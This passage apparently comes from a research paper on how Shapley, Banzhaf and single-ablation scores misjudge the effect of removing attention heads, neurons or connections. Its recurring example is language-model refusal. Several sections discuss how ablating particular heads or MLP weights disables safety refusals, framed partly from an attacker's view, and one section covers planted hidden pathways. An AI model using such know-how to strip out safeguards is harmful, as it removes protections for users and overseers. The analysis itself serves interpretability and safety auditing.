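| 2 | all necessary | t | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | any one suffices | (1 − t)² | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 | all necessary | t² | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 10 | any one suffices | (1 − t)⁹ | 1/10 | 1/512 | 0 |
| 10 | all necessary | t⁹ | 1/10 | 1/512 | 1 |

*The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) gives the same Banzhaf formula for k jointly necessary players. The numbers don't depend on how many other heads the model has, as long as those heads don't affect refusal.

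The last row matters most for pruning. If a model refuses only when ten particular heads are all intact, each head has a Banzhaf value of about 0.002. An engineer who deletes every head scoring below 0.01 will delete all ten, though deleting any one of them is enough to end the refusals.

The scores match in each pair of rows because the two games are mirror images. For any value function v, the mirrored function is v*(S) = v(N) − v(N \ S). A component's contribution to S in the mirrored game equals its contribution, in the original game, to the coalition of all the other components outside S. If each component is in S with probability t, it is outside with probability 1 − t, so the mirrored curve is m(1 − t). This curve has the same area (the Shapley value) and the same height at t = 1/2 (the Banzhaf value) as the original. But mirroring turns "any one suffices" into "all necessary", so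 a network and its mirror image can have identical scores even if removing a head affects them very differently.

The shape of the curve shows whether a score will overstate or understate the effect of removing a component. If m falls as t rises, other components can substitute for this one, and removing it will have less effect than its Shapley value suggests. If m rises, the component works jointly with others, and removing it will have more effect than that value suggests. If the components' contributions simply add up, m is flat and all three scores agree. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, overlook this last case when they claim to prove that leave-one-out values can't be Shapley values except in a degenerate situation. Their proof correctly separates out the single-ablation term, which enters the Shapley value with weight 1/n, but the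 remaining terms can bring the total back to the leave-one-out value.

Measuring both ends of the curve would distinguish the two models with two heads. At t = 0, the component is turned on while everything else is off, which is roughly what Chen and colleagues did when they restored a single edge. A redundant head has m(0) = 1 and m(1) = 0, while a jointly necessary head has m(0) = 0 and m(1) = 1. But measuring only the ends can miss effects between them. In the model that refuses when at least two of three heads are on, m(t) is 2t(1 − t), which is zero at both ends. Testing the heads one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters, whether the other two are both on or both off.

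One can also choose t to suit the planned change. For pruning, Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues dropped neurons at random and found the drop rate at which the network's predictions varied most. They took this rate as a sign of how many neurons the pruned network would need, and scored each neuron with the corresponding keep probability. This is sensible, since a neuron that survives pruning works only with the other survivors. It is still an approximation, because pruning keeps the highest scorers rather than a random sample. By the same reasoning, someone who plans to remove one head and leave the rest alone should use t = 1.

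### When the scores rank components differently

Scores can also rank components in the wrong order, which does more harm than inflated values when people use scores only to choose which components to delete, as they often do. Suppose a model with three heads refuses ten harmful prompts. It refuses six of them if A or C is on, and the other four only if B and C are both on. Head A's Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 6/10 × 1/2 = 0.3, and B's are both 4/10 × 1/2 = 0.2. An attacker who deletes A because it scores higher than B prevents no refusals, since C can still produce all six, whereas deleting B would have prevented four.

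Shapley and Banzhaf values can also disagree with each other, but only if there are at least four components. The reason is clearest from the difference between two components' curves, which simplifies to

$$m_i(t) - m_j(t) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} t^{|T|}(1-t)^{\,n-2-|T|}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\bigr]$$

The bracket is the effect of swapping j for i while the coalition T of other components stays on. With three components, T is either empty or contains the one remaining component, so the difference is a straight line in t, and its average equals its value at the midpoint. The gap between any two components' Shapley values therefore equals the gap between their Banzhaf values, and the two scores rank the components the same way. With four components, the difference can be a parabola whose average and midpoint value have opposite signs, so the two scores can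 rank a pair of components in opposite orders.

Suppose a model has four heads, A, B, C and D, and is given eight harmful prompts. It refuses five of the prompts only if A, C and D are all on, and the other three only if B and C are both on. The scores follow from the table above, because they add across prompts. Head A's Shapley value is 5/8 × 1/3, and its Banzhaf value is 5/8 × 1/4.

| Head | m(t) | Shapley | Banzhaf | Single ablation |
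|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5t²/8 | 0.208 | 0.156 | 0.625 |
| B | 3t/8 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.375 |
| C | 5t²/8 + 3t/8 | 0.396 | 0.344 | 1 |
| D | 5t²/8 | 0.208 | 0.156 | 0.625 |

The Shapley values add up to 1, as they should, and rank A above B. The Banzhaf values reverse that order. The curves of A and B cross at t = 3/5, so B matters more when fewer than 60% of the other heads are on, and A matters more when the rest of the model is nearly intact. Here the Shapley ranking matches the effects of single deletions and the Banzhaf ranking doesn't, whereas both rankings were wrong in the example with three heads.

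*Discrepancies among TU Games Solutions* (Merlin, Valognes and Pai, 2004) discusses a 1971 proposal for amending the Canadian constitution. An amendment would have needed Ontario, Quebec, two of the four Atlantic provinces, and either British Columbia with one prairie province or all three prairie provinces. Each prairie province has a larger Shapley share of the power than each Atlantic province (4.17% against 2.98%) but a smaller Banzhaf share (5.45% against 5.94%). An Atlantic province can change the result in slightly more coalitions, but more of the coalitions where a prairie province can do so already include most of the other provinces, and the Shapley value gives each of those large coalitions more weight.

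Saari and Sieberg (1999), in *Some Surprising Properties of Power Indices*, report that with more than three players, the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings can in principle be exact opposites. They also describe a single 15-player game in which different power indices produce over a trillion different rankings of the players, out of about 1.3 trillion possible orders.

Merlin and colleagues estimated how often such disagreements happen. They assumed that all coalitions of the same size have the same value, apart from independent random noise. Under this assumption, the Shapley and Banzhaf values order a given pair of players differently with probability 0.10 with four players and 0.43 with twelve, and the probability approaches 1/2 as the number of players grows. They also compared both values with single ablation for three players, where the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings coincide. Single ablation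 ordered a given pair differently from both values a quarter of the time. It produced the same full ranking in 44% of games and the exact reverse in about 4%.

Extending their calculation to twelve players gives a probability of 0.27 that the Shapley value and single ablation rank a pair in opposite orders, and 0.49 for the Banzhaf value and single ablation. Under these assumptions, a Banzhaf ranking of many components is hardly better than a coin toss for predicting which of two single deletions will do more damage. Such disagreements are probably less common in real networks. Switching off one more head often changes little, so similar coalitions have similar values, a pattern missing from this model's noise.

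The formula for the difference also shows when the three scores cannot reverse the order of two components. If replacing j with i never lowers v, whichever other components are on, then every term is zero or positive and all three scores rank i at least as high as j. This is why Merlin and colleagues find no reversals in votes where each voter has a fixed weight and a proposal needs a fixed total to pass. Reversals can occur only when i adds more than j alongside some components and less alongside others, as may happen with heads that serve different functions in a language model.

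### What theorems rule out

Naudot and colleagues test whether a score equals the effect of removing a component, and the Shapley and Banzhaf values both fail. They also consider a weaker requirement called counterfactuality, which concerns only the score's sign. A positive score must mean that removing the component from the full network lowers v, a negative score that removal raises v, and a zero score that removal leaves v unchanged. Of the scores they study for single players, only the single-ablation effect always meets this requirement.

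They prove that Shapley and Banzhaf values also meet it if the game is strictly monotone, meaning that adding any component to any coalition raises v. Every marginal contribution is then positive, so their averages are too. The guarantee can fail if components merely never lower v. In the model where either of two heads suffices, for example, each head scores 1/2, but removing either one alone leaves v unchanged because the other is a perfect backup.

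Even where the guarantee holds, it does not limit how small the effect of removing a component can be. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful prompts with either of two heads on, all of them with both on, and none with both off. The game is strictly monotone and each head has a Shapley value of 0.5, but removing one head lowers the refusal rate by only 0.01.

A Shapley value does limit the possible effect of removal in one way. If no component ever lowers v, all the terms in the Shapley value are zero or positive, and one of them is the removal effect divided by n. The removal effect is therefore at most n times the Shapley value:

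$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) \;\le\; n\,\phi_i$$

In GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, a Shapley value of 0.001 guarantees that removing the head lowers v by no more than 0.144. This limit is 144 times the Shapley value, so a value of 0.01 guarantees nothing if v runs from 0 to 1. For the Banzhaf value the multiplier is 2¹⁴³, which makes the limit useless. A high score doesn't guarantee that removing the head has a large effect. Suppose a model refuses whenever one head is on, and also when that head is off but the 143 others are all on. The head's Shapley value is 143/144, yet deleting it from the full model has no effect on refusal.

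The best-known negative result in this area concerns scores for a model's inputs, such as the income and credit history in a loan application. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an input's score shows how the output responds to a small change in that input. They considered all scoring methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the inputs' scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the replacement values. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP, the most widely used application of Shapley values to inputs, and integrated gradients both have these properties.

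They proved that one can choose any number as the score and any behaviour near the input's present value, and some model will have both. A score depends on what the model does all the way out to the replacement value. By changing the model far from the present value, one can produce any score without altering the local behaviour at all. It follows that no test based only on the score can beat random guessing in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues express this as

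$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity and sensitivity are the guaranteed rates of correct "no" and correct "yes" answers. A coin flip already reaches the limit, with a rate of 1/2 for both.

The theorem needs three conditions. The input must vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values. Some replacement values must lie outside the small range the question is about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain the altered ones, as the class of ordinary neural networks is.

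Ablation doesn't meet the first two conditions. A component in these games is either on or off, and switching it off moves it all the way to its replacement value, so there are no intermediate values left to examine. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to removing a component, and citing it against Neuron Shapley would be a mistake. But a similar conclusion holds for a much simpler reason. With two heads, A's Shapley value is the average of its contributions with B off and with B on. A has removal effect e and Shapley value φ if it contributes e with B on and 2φ − e with B off. If v is unrestricted, any pair of values for e and φ is possible.

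The original theorem comes closer to applying when researchers adjust a neuron instead of deleting it. A neuron's output varies continuously, its replacement value may be far from its present one, and the output of later layers can depend on it in a complicated way. That last condition can fail for a neuron near the network's output, where its effect may be almost linear. Sun and colleagues' successful repairs show that a Shapley-style ranking can still be a good guide to which neurons to adjust. The theorem describes the worst case, which training may not produce.

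Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks to see whether training usually avoids the problem. They trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks. Simpler local methods, such as the gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data, but not on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. Two measurements of v, one with a component and one without it, are enough to find out what removing that component does.

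Correlated inputs raise further problems. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that adding up scores for single inputs can't reproduce some very simple functions of one correlated group, and it proposes scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on there being many different models that fit the data well, a problem that doesn't arise when someone removes a head from one fixed network.

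### The case for averaging

A defender of Shapley values can accept all of these examples, because the formula is meant to divide credit, not to predict the effect of a single deletion. Naudot and colleagues similarly suggest using the single-ablation effect for direct decisions about single components, and Shapley or Banzhaf values to see more broadly how components contribute across many subsets.

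They also cite work arguing that when Shapley scores misrepresent what is relevant to a model's output, the choice of v may be at fault. That is often true, but it doesn't explain the example with two heads, where v is exactly the behaviour of interest. A model that survives the loss of a head can still have the same scores as one that doesn't.

A better argument for averaging is that single ablation can also seriously mislead, because it gives no credit to redundant components. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of two representations that play the same critical role in a prediction, either of which would be enough. Each has a leave-one-out value of zero, while their Shapley values are equal and positive. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the theory of causation behind such experiments, in which C causes E only if E wouldn't have happened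 without C. When several causes are each sufficient, none of them passes that test, so Mueller concludes that researchers who change one component at a time will systematically miss such causes.

Naudot and colleagues prove that if adding a component never lowers v, and v is nonzero for at least one coalition, then at least one component has a positive Shapley value and at least one has a positive Banzhaf value. Under the same conditions, single ablation can give every component a score of zero, as it does in the two-of-three model.

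Averages are therefore useful for finding components to investigate, but not for deciding which ones can safely be deleted. Mueller similarly argues that someone who wants to understand how a model will generalise should also study some components that affect the output only indirectly, while including those that affect it directly may be enough for editing or pruning.

Averaged scores can also fail to reveal backups when there are many of them. With ten interchangeable heads, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/512, which an auditor could easily mistake for zero. The Shapley value of 1/10 is easier to notice, but it still understates what each head can do, because switching on any one of them while the other nine are off fully restores refusal.

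## How do the players, the measured behaviour and the replacement value change the score?

A component's score depends on which parts are chosen as players, what behaviour v measures, and what value replaces a part that is switched off. The Shapley and Banzhaf formulas take v as given, so they can't show whether these choices were sensible. Different choices can give the same component different scores, each correct for the game those choices define.

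### Splitting one head into two players

In the model that refuses when either of two heads is on, heads A and B each have a Shapley value of 1/2. Suppose an engineer counts head A as two players, because its output has two halves and the head works only when both are on. The network hasn't changed, but there are now three players and six orders in which they can come on. Head B turns refusal on unless both halves of A come before it, which happens in two of the six orders, so B's Shapley value is 2/3. Each half of A turns refusal on only when it comes after the other half and before B, which happens in one of the six orders. Each half therefore gets 1/6, and A's total is 1/3.

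B now seems to matter twice as much as A, although the two heads are perfect substitutes. If either half of A is enough by itself, A seems to matter twice as much as B.

| How head A enters the game | A's Shapley total | B's Shapley value | A's Banzhaf total | B's Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two halves, both necessary | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Two halves, either enough | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

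A's Banzhaf total stays at 1/2 because the coalitions that contain only one half cancel when the two halves' scores are added. This holds for any player split in two, but not for one split in three, and B's score can still change. The Shapley value has no such guarantee. If A consists of k parts that are all necessary, A's Shapley total is 1/(k + 1). A head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers for each token, so counting each number as a player could reduce the head's total from 1/2 to 1/65.

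In every row of the table, deleting head A changes nothing and deleting both heads ends the refusals. The symmetry axiom doesn't prevent the discrepancy in scores, because it requires equal scores only for interchangeable players, and half a head isn't interchangeable with a whole one.

Players have no natural size. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) note in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* that a transformer's components could be whole attention blocks, single heads or even single parameters. They used 22,720 filters as the components of one image classifier and 82,944 rows of weight matrices for another. The safest choice is the unit that someone plans to change. For example, if an engineer can only delete whole heads, each head should be one player.

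### Parts that aren't in the game

Shapley values divide v(N) − v(∅) among the players. A part that isn't a player stays on in every coalition, including the empty one, so whatever it achieves alone is subtracted before the division. Suppose refusal involves one attention head and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, the block of neurons in a layer). If both are players, each gets 1/2, whether the model needs both or can refuse with either one. If only the head is a player, it gets 0 when either part is enough and 1 when both are necessary. That 1 includes the half that the MLP would have received as a player.

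Much of a safeguard can be outside the attention heads. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training, using one pair with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. They tested only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. On 100 such prompts for the smaller pair, copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, and copying all the attention weights produced 8. On three sets of 30 prompts, tried with both pairs, copying the MLP weights always produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights.

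These numbers define a game with two players, the attention weights and the MLP weights, where "off" means using the partner model's weights. The prompts were chosen so that v, the number of refusals, is about 0 with both players off and about 100 with both on. The attention weights add 8 refusals when the MLP weights are off and 39 when they are on, so their Shapley value is the average, 23.5. The MLP weights get the other 76.5. These values are rough because the models' answers are partly random and each pair of models may also differ in other weights.

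A game with only attention heads as players would miss most of this. In the safety-trained model, the MLP weights alone would account for 61 of the 100 refusals, and the heads would divide the remaining 39. In the partner model, the heads would divide only 8. Readers could not detect the missing refusals from the head scores, because in both models the scores would add up exactly to the total being divided.

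The experiment locates the difference between two models, so it doesn't show that attention is unimportant for refusal. A head that recognises harmful requests in both models would make no difference when copied from one to the other, even if deleting it would end the refusals. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that ablating a few heads can disable a model's safeguards. The MLP weights also carried over a tendency to refuse too much. The model that received them refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the model that received the attention weights.

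### Four ways to measure refusal

A language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token it could produce next, then converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers can measure a behaviour at different stages, using the difference between the logits of two possible answers, the probability of one answer or its logarithm, or a yes-or-no result such as whether the answer was correct. They can also let the model write a full response and have a person or another model judge it.

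The choice of measure can make independent heads look redundant or jointly necessary. Suppose heads A and B each add 5 to the log-odds of refusal, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of refusal, whatever else is on. If the model chooses between only two tokens, "refuse" and "comply", the log-odds equal the difference between their logits. With both heads off, the log-odds are −2 for a blatant request and −8 for a subtle one. The table shows A's contribution under each measure. In the last row, the model refuses if p is above 1/2.

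| Measure | Blatant request, B off | Blatant request, B on | Subtle request, B off | Subtle request, B on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Log-probability | 2.08 | 0.05 | 4.95 | 2.92 |
| Probability | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Refuses or not | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the yes-or-no measure, either head is enough for the blatant request, but the subtle one needs both. The heads don't interact when the behaviour is measured in log-odds. Both descriptions are correct, because the yes-or-no measure records only whether the log-odds pass a threshold. An "OR gate" found with a yes-or-no measure may therefore be two heads whose effects simply add up to more than the threshold.

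The values for the blatant request are small because of saturation. Once a probability is close to 1, further support for the answer hardly raises it. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of how the language model Llama 2 handles competing instructions, points out that a rise from 99% to 99.9999% adds only 0.01 to the log-probability, but it adds 9.2 to the log-odds. Probability saturates at both ends, while log-probability saturates only at the top, so log-probability still changes noticeably when a very unlikely answer becomes more or less likely.

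Many researchers prefer logit differences for this reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses them instead of the share of predictions that flipped, and Shah and colleagues subtract the highest logit among the wrong answers from the correct answer's logit. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares measures on sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. With the same prompts and replacement activations, the logit difference detected both known heads that work against the right answer, while probability detected only one. Probability can miss such heads because it has little room to fall when it is already close to zero.

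A logit difference only covers the tokens someone chose, so it can count a response as a refusal when the model begins with "Sorry" and then gives the instructions anyway, or miss a refusal with an opening nobody anticipated. Zong and colleagues instead read every response. They counted only explicit rejections on grounds of harm as refusals, which excluded evasive answers that gave away nothing dangerous and might be just as safe.

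Judged rates are also noisy, because the responses are randomly sampled. Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into seven blocks of four layers and copied them one at a time, always choosing the block that added the most refusals. The count rose from 13 with one block to 64 with six, then fell to 61 with all seven. They take this and similar drops as evidence that the blocks interact. They may be right, but chance could easily produce a difference of three in a hundred. The search also makes such drops more likely, because each earlier count is the highest among the blocks tried at that step and may be inflated by chance, while at the last step only one block is left to try.

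*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a practical guide to replacing activations, bases its advice on what an experiment is meant to find out. An online version recommends using several measures, at least one of them roughly linear in the logits. For safety work, it makes sense to use judged responses to test whether a deletion makes a model comply, and log-odds to measure how close the model is to complying. A score computed on a separate probe, like the stereotype classifier described earlier, measures neither.

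### Five values to put in a head's place

Suppose an attention head adds 5 to a refusal logit on every prompt and 1 more if the prompt is harmful. On a harmful prompt, its output is 6, so switching it off changes the logit by the difference between 6 and the replacement value the researcher chooses.

| Replacement | Value written in | Effect on a harmful prompt | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|---|
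| Zero | 0 | 6 | Losing everything the head adds |
| Dataset mean, half the prompts harmful | 5.5 | 0.5 | Losing what distinguishes this prompt from the average one |
| Resampled from a random prompt in that dataset | 5 or 6 | 1 or 0, on average 0.5 | Receiving the head's output for some other prompt |
| Counterfactual, from a harmless version of the prompt | 5 | 1 | Losing the signal that the prompt is harmful |
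| Optimised constant for that dataset | 5.5 | 0.5 | The least damage possible with a fixed value |

The last row assumes that the optimisation minimises the squared error in this logit. The head's Shapley value, Banzhaf value and single-ablation effect are equal within each row because its contribution to the logit doesn't depend on the other heads. The scores differ between rows only because the replacement value differs.

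*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, describes the difference by splitting a head's output into a constant average and a part that varies with the input. Zero replacement removes both, and mean replacement removes only the varying part. Deleting a head's weights sets its output to zero, so the effect here is 6. If an engineer deletes the weights but adds the head's average output to a later layer as a constant, the effect is 0.5. Ghorbani and Zou write of "zeroing out" filters, but they used each filter's mean, so their scores describe deletion with the average added back.

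Replacing a head's output with the mean can also hide what a safety researcher is looking for. If a share h of the dataset is harmful, the mean is 5 + h and the effect on a harmful prompt is 1 − h. People often measure refusal on harmful prompts only. If they also take the mean over those prompts, h is 1, the replacement is 6, and a head that detects harmful requests scores zero. The optimised constant has the same defect, because 6 is also the best fixed value when every prompt is harmful. Including harmless prompts in the dataset, or using a harmless counterfactual, avoids this.

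Counterfactual replacement lets researchers choose which information to remove. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing its activations with those from an Italian version shows where the model represents the language, and using those from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. A swap doesn't affect a component that has the same activations on both prompts. A head that only encodes that the answer is a place would score zero in the second experiment, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

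### Looking for the least harmful replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that a replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect researchers usually want to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, making the model treat the input as a different one or leaving it with contradictory signals.

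Their solution is to use the constant that does the least damage. If A(x) is the component's output on input x, and M(x, a) is the model's output when a replaces it, the optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\bigl(M(x,a),\, M(x)\bigr)$$

where the loss L measures how far the altered output is from the original. No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower expected loss. The loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, and the best constant is at least as good as the average. Any extra damage from zero, the mean or a resampled value must therefore come from spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no more information about the input than they do.

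Li and Janson found that the choice of replacement value made a large difference in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to supply the right name. For the median attention head or MLP, the loss under optimal replacement was 11.1% of the loss under zero replacement, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under mean replacement. The ranking of components also changed. Its rank correlation with the ranking from counterfactual prompts, which use different names in the same sentence, was 0.907 for optimal replacement, about 0.83 for the mean and for resampling, and 0.590 for zero.

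The best constant for one head can depend on which other heads are off, which complicates its use in a Shapley game. Optimising it again for every coalition would take far too much computation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, instead learns one vector per component in advance, starting from the component's mean and adjusting the vector for up to 1,000 steps. This vector is close to the least harmful choice when only its component is off, but it may not be when fifty others are off too.

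The choice of replacement value matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the drops in grammatical accuracy caused by zero and mean replacement. The correlation between them was 0.988 to 0.999 in five model families whose average activations are close to zero, including Llama and Mistral, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. Checking the averages beforehand takes little compute and shows whether the choice between these two replacements is likely to matter.

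A counterfactual can reorder components for a different reason. Guo, Du and Chen (2026) tested factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" on GPT-2 small in *Beyond Importance*. They replaced the output of each layer's attention or MLP with zero, or with its output from another prompt that was about equally difficult for the model. The first layer's MLP ranked ninth of 24 components when outputs were zeroed and first when they were swapped, and swapping its output had more than twice the effect of zeroing it. In the Yahoo example, inserting its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the right answer from first place to 95th.

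Wrong information therefore hurt the model more than no information. The effect of the swap fell by more than half when the other prompt asked for the same kind of fact, so this MLP seems to carry information about the kind of fact requested. The result for replacement with zero is the one to use when planning to delete the MLP, but the swap is more relevant when the concern is an attacker who can insert a misleading signal.

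### States the network has never been in

Even when every replacement value comes from a real prompt, the combination may be one that no prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first neuron's value from one and the second's from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the neuron axes.

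This matters more for averaged scores than for single ablation, which changes one component of an intact network. In GPT-2 small, half the weight in a head's Shapley value falls on coalitions in which at least 72 of the other 143 heads are off. With resampling, each of those heads could carry information about a different prompt. Training didn't prepare the later layers for such a mixture, so v may measure disruption from the mixture instead of the loss of a particular mechanism. Shah and colleagues warn that ablation moves activations away from their usual distribution rather than truly removing components, and they present their scores as predictions of the effects of that shift.

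Grant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unusual state. In harmless ones, the change lies in directions that later layers ignore. "Pernicious" ones activate pathways that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs, so an intervention can produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason.

Zhang and Nanda found a probable example of a misleading state in GPT-2 small. One early head helps the model detect that a name has occurred twice. When they added random noise to the repeated name, the head appeared to harm performance, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. When they replaced the name with another one, which kept the sentence ordinary, the anomaly didn't occur. They regard this as tentative evidence that the noise had disrupted the head's normal behaviour.

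Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether such cases can be caught by measuring how far the altered activations are from natural ones. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew which interventions had succeeded only because of them.

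Researchers ran about 1.4 million interventions intended to make a model give another prompt's answer, for example "she" instead of "he". In the pronoun task, two standard distance measures were worse than chance at identifying which successful interventions relied on a planted pathway, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those successes, which used the wrong mechanism, were if anything closer to natural activations than the other successes.

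Liu and Chen's better test forced each neuron in the later layers back into its normal range and measured how much of the effect disappeared. It scored at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 0.70 in the three larger models when only the combination of neurons was unusual. In models without planted pathways, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. It flagged about 30% in one setting in Qwen2.5-7B, where the search for an intervention excluded the directions that normally carry the answer. Wrong-mechanism effects may therefore be rare in ordinary experiments, but Liu and Chen didn't test coalitions with half a model's heads turned off. No distance measure can be trusted to rule such effects out.

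### FlyHack: 604 connections tested one by one

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, October 2026), a study of a simulated fruit fly's visual system, found that the choice of players, measured behaviour and replacement value all affected the results. The network, called flyvis, copies the wiring of 64 cell types from anatomical maps and learned to estimate motion from video. It has 604 types of connection, few enough to ablate each one and measure the true effect. Dhawan did this for two behaviours in each of ten trained versions of the network, giving 20 tests. The behaviours were the response to a moving grating and the reversed response to a grating whose contrast keeps flipping.

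Dhawan replaced the current that a connection normally carries with one of four values: zero, the connection's average current during the same video, its average current during other videos with different directions of motion (the held-out mean), or its current during the other behaviour (the counterfactual).

The scores under test were integrated gradients and edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effect of a replacement from a single gradient. Neither is an exact Shapley value, but both need a replacement value. For a connection with strength w, edge attribution patching estimates the effect on the behaviour M as

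$$w\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w} - \langle \nabla_x M,\, r\rangle$$

The first term estimates the effect of removing the connection, and the second corrects for the replacement current r, which enters the receiving cells' input x. With zero replacement, r is zero, so the second term is too. If someone computes the score for zero replacement but then ablates with the mean, the score omits this correction.

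The table compares scores with true effects. The first two columns of numbers are rank correlations over all 604 connections, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The third column shows how well a score separates the 20 most important connections from the rest, where 0.5 is chance. The last column is the fraction of the score's top 20 that are among those 20.

| Method | Score built for | Tested against | Correlation, moving grating | Correlation, flipping grating | Separation of top 20 | Share of top 20 right |
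|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | zero | zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 0.936 | 0.473 |
| Integrated gradients | zero | held-out mean | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.918 | 0.440 |
| Integrated gradients | held-out mean | held-out mean | 0.565 | 0.385 | 0.947 | 0.505 |
| Integrated gradients | zero | counterfactual | 0.218 | −0.061 | 0.927 | 0.453 |
| Integrated gradients | counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.638 | 0.118 | 0.948 | 0.490 |
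| Edge attribution patching | zero | zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 0.500 |
| Edge attribution patching | zero | held-out mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 | 0.485 |
| Edge attribution patching | held-out mean | held-out mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 0.655 |
| Edge attribution patching | zero | counterfactual | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.943 | 0.480 |
| Edge attribution patching | counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 | 0.570 |

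For edge attribution patching and the held-out mean, using the same replacement for the score and the ablation raised the average correlation from 0.126 to 0.872. The correlation also rose from 0.132 to 0.783 among the top 100 connections by true effect, so the gain didn't come only from reordering connections with almost no effect. Using different replacements did much less harm to the search for important connections, since separation of the top 20 stayed above 0.91 in every row.

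Even with the held-out mean on both sides, the two methods still ranked some of the most important connections too low. Of the 400 entries in the 20 true top-20 lists, integrated gradients ranked 127 (32%) outside its own top 40, and edge attribution patching ranked 72 (18%) outside its own. An auditor who examined only a method's 40 highest-scoring connections would have missed the ones that method ranked lower.

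A bad replacement value also created a false pattern. Scores computed with zero as the replacement seemed to miss inhibitory connections especially often when compared with effects measured using the average from the same video. Inhibitory connections made up 56% of the misses for integrated gradients and 63% for edge attribution patching. When both the scores and the measured effects used the held-out mean, the shares were 44% and 50%, close to the 43–46% of important connections that were inhibitory.

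The average from the same video carries information about that video. Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that could reproduce the network's responses to at least six of eight clips while the rest were ablated. With zero as the replacement value, the search found no such set of up to 60 connections in any of the ten networks. With the same-video average, it succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. In 13 of those 16, the set contained no path from the light-sensitive cells to the output, so the information about the video was coming from the replacement currents. A mean over harmful prompts similarly preserves the signal that a prompt is harmful.

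The measure of behaviour also produced false successes. Dhawan first accepted any set of connections that kept more than 80% of the original output on one clip, with no upper limit, and found sets of two to eight connections. Some of these amplified the output more than a thousandfold. When the test also required roughly the right direction and size, the sets reproduced the output on at most two of the eight clips.

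The mechanism looked more compact when the players were individual connections rather than cell types. In another test, on ten networks, Dhawan started with a core of 21 cell types and added more until the cells that detect motion had roughly their normal tuning. This worked in six networks and took four to nine extra types, which amounted to 71 to 164 connections. Dhawan could then discard all but 13 to 31 of those connections. Part of this difference arises because switching on one cell type switches on many connections at once. The result also depended on the measure, since only two of the six original sets still passed when the strength of the response also had to be within a factor of two of normal.

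## Can scores for pairs and groups recover what single scores lose?

Scores for groups can recover everything that single scores lose, but only if researchers score every possible group, and n components form 2ⁿ groups. Researchers therefore stop at pairs or small groups. This loses some information again, and the scoring formula determines which information is lost.

### What a group adds beyond its subgroups

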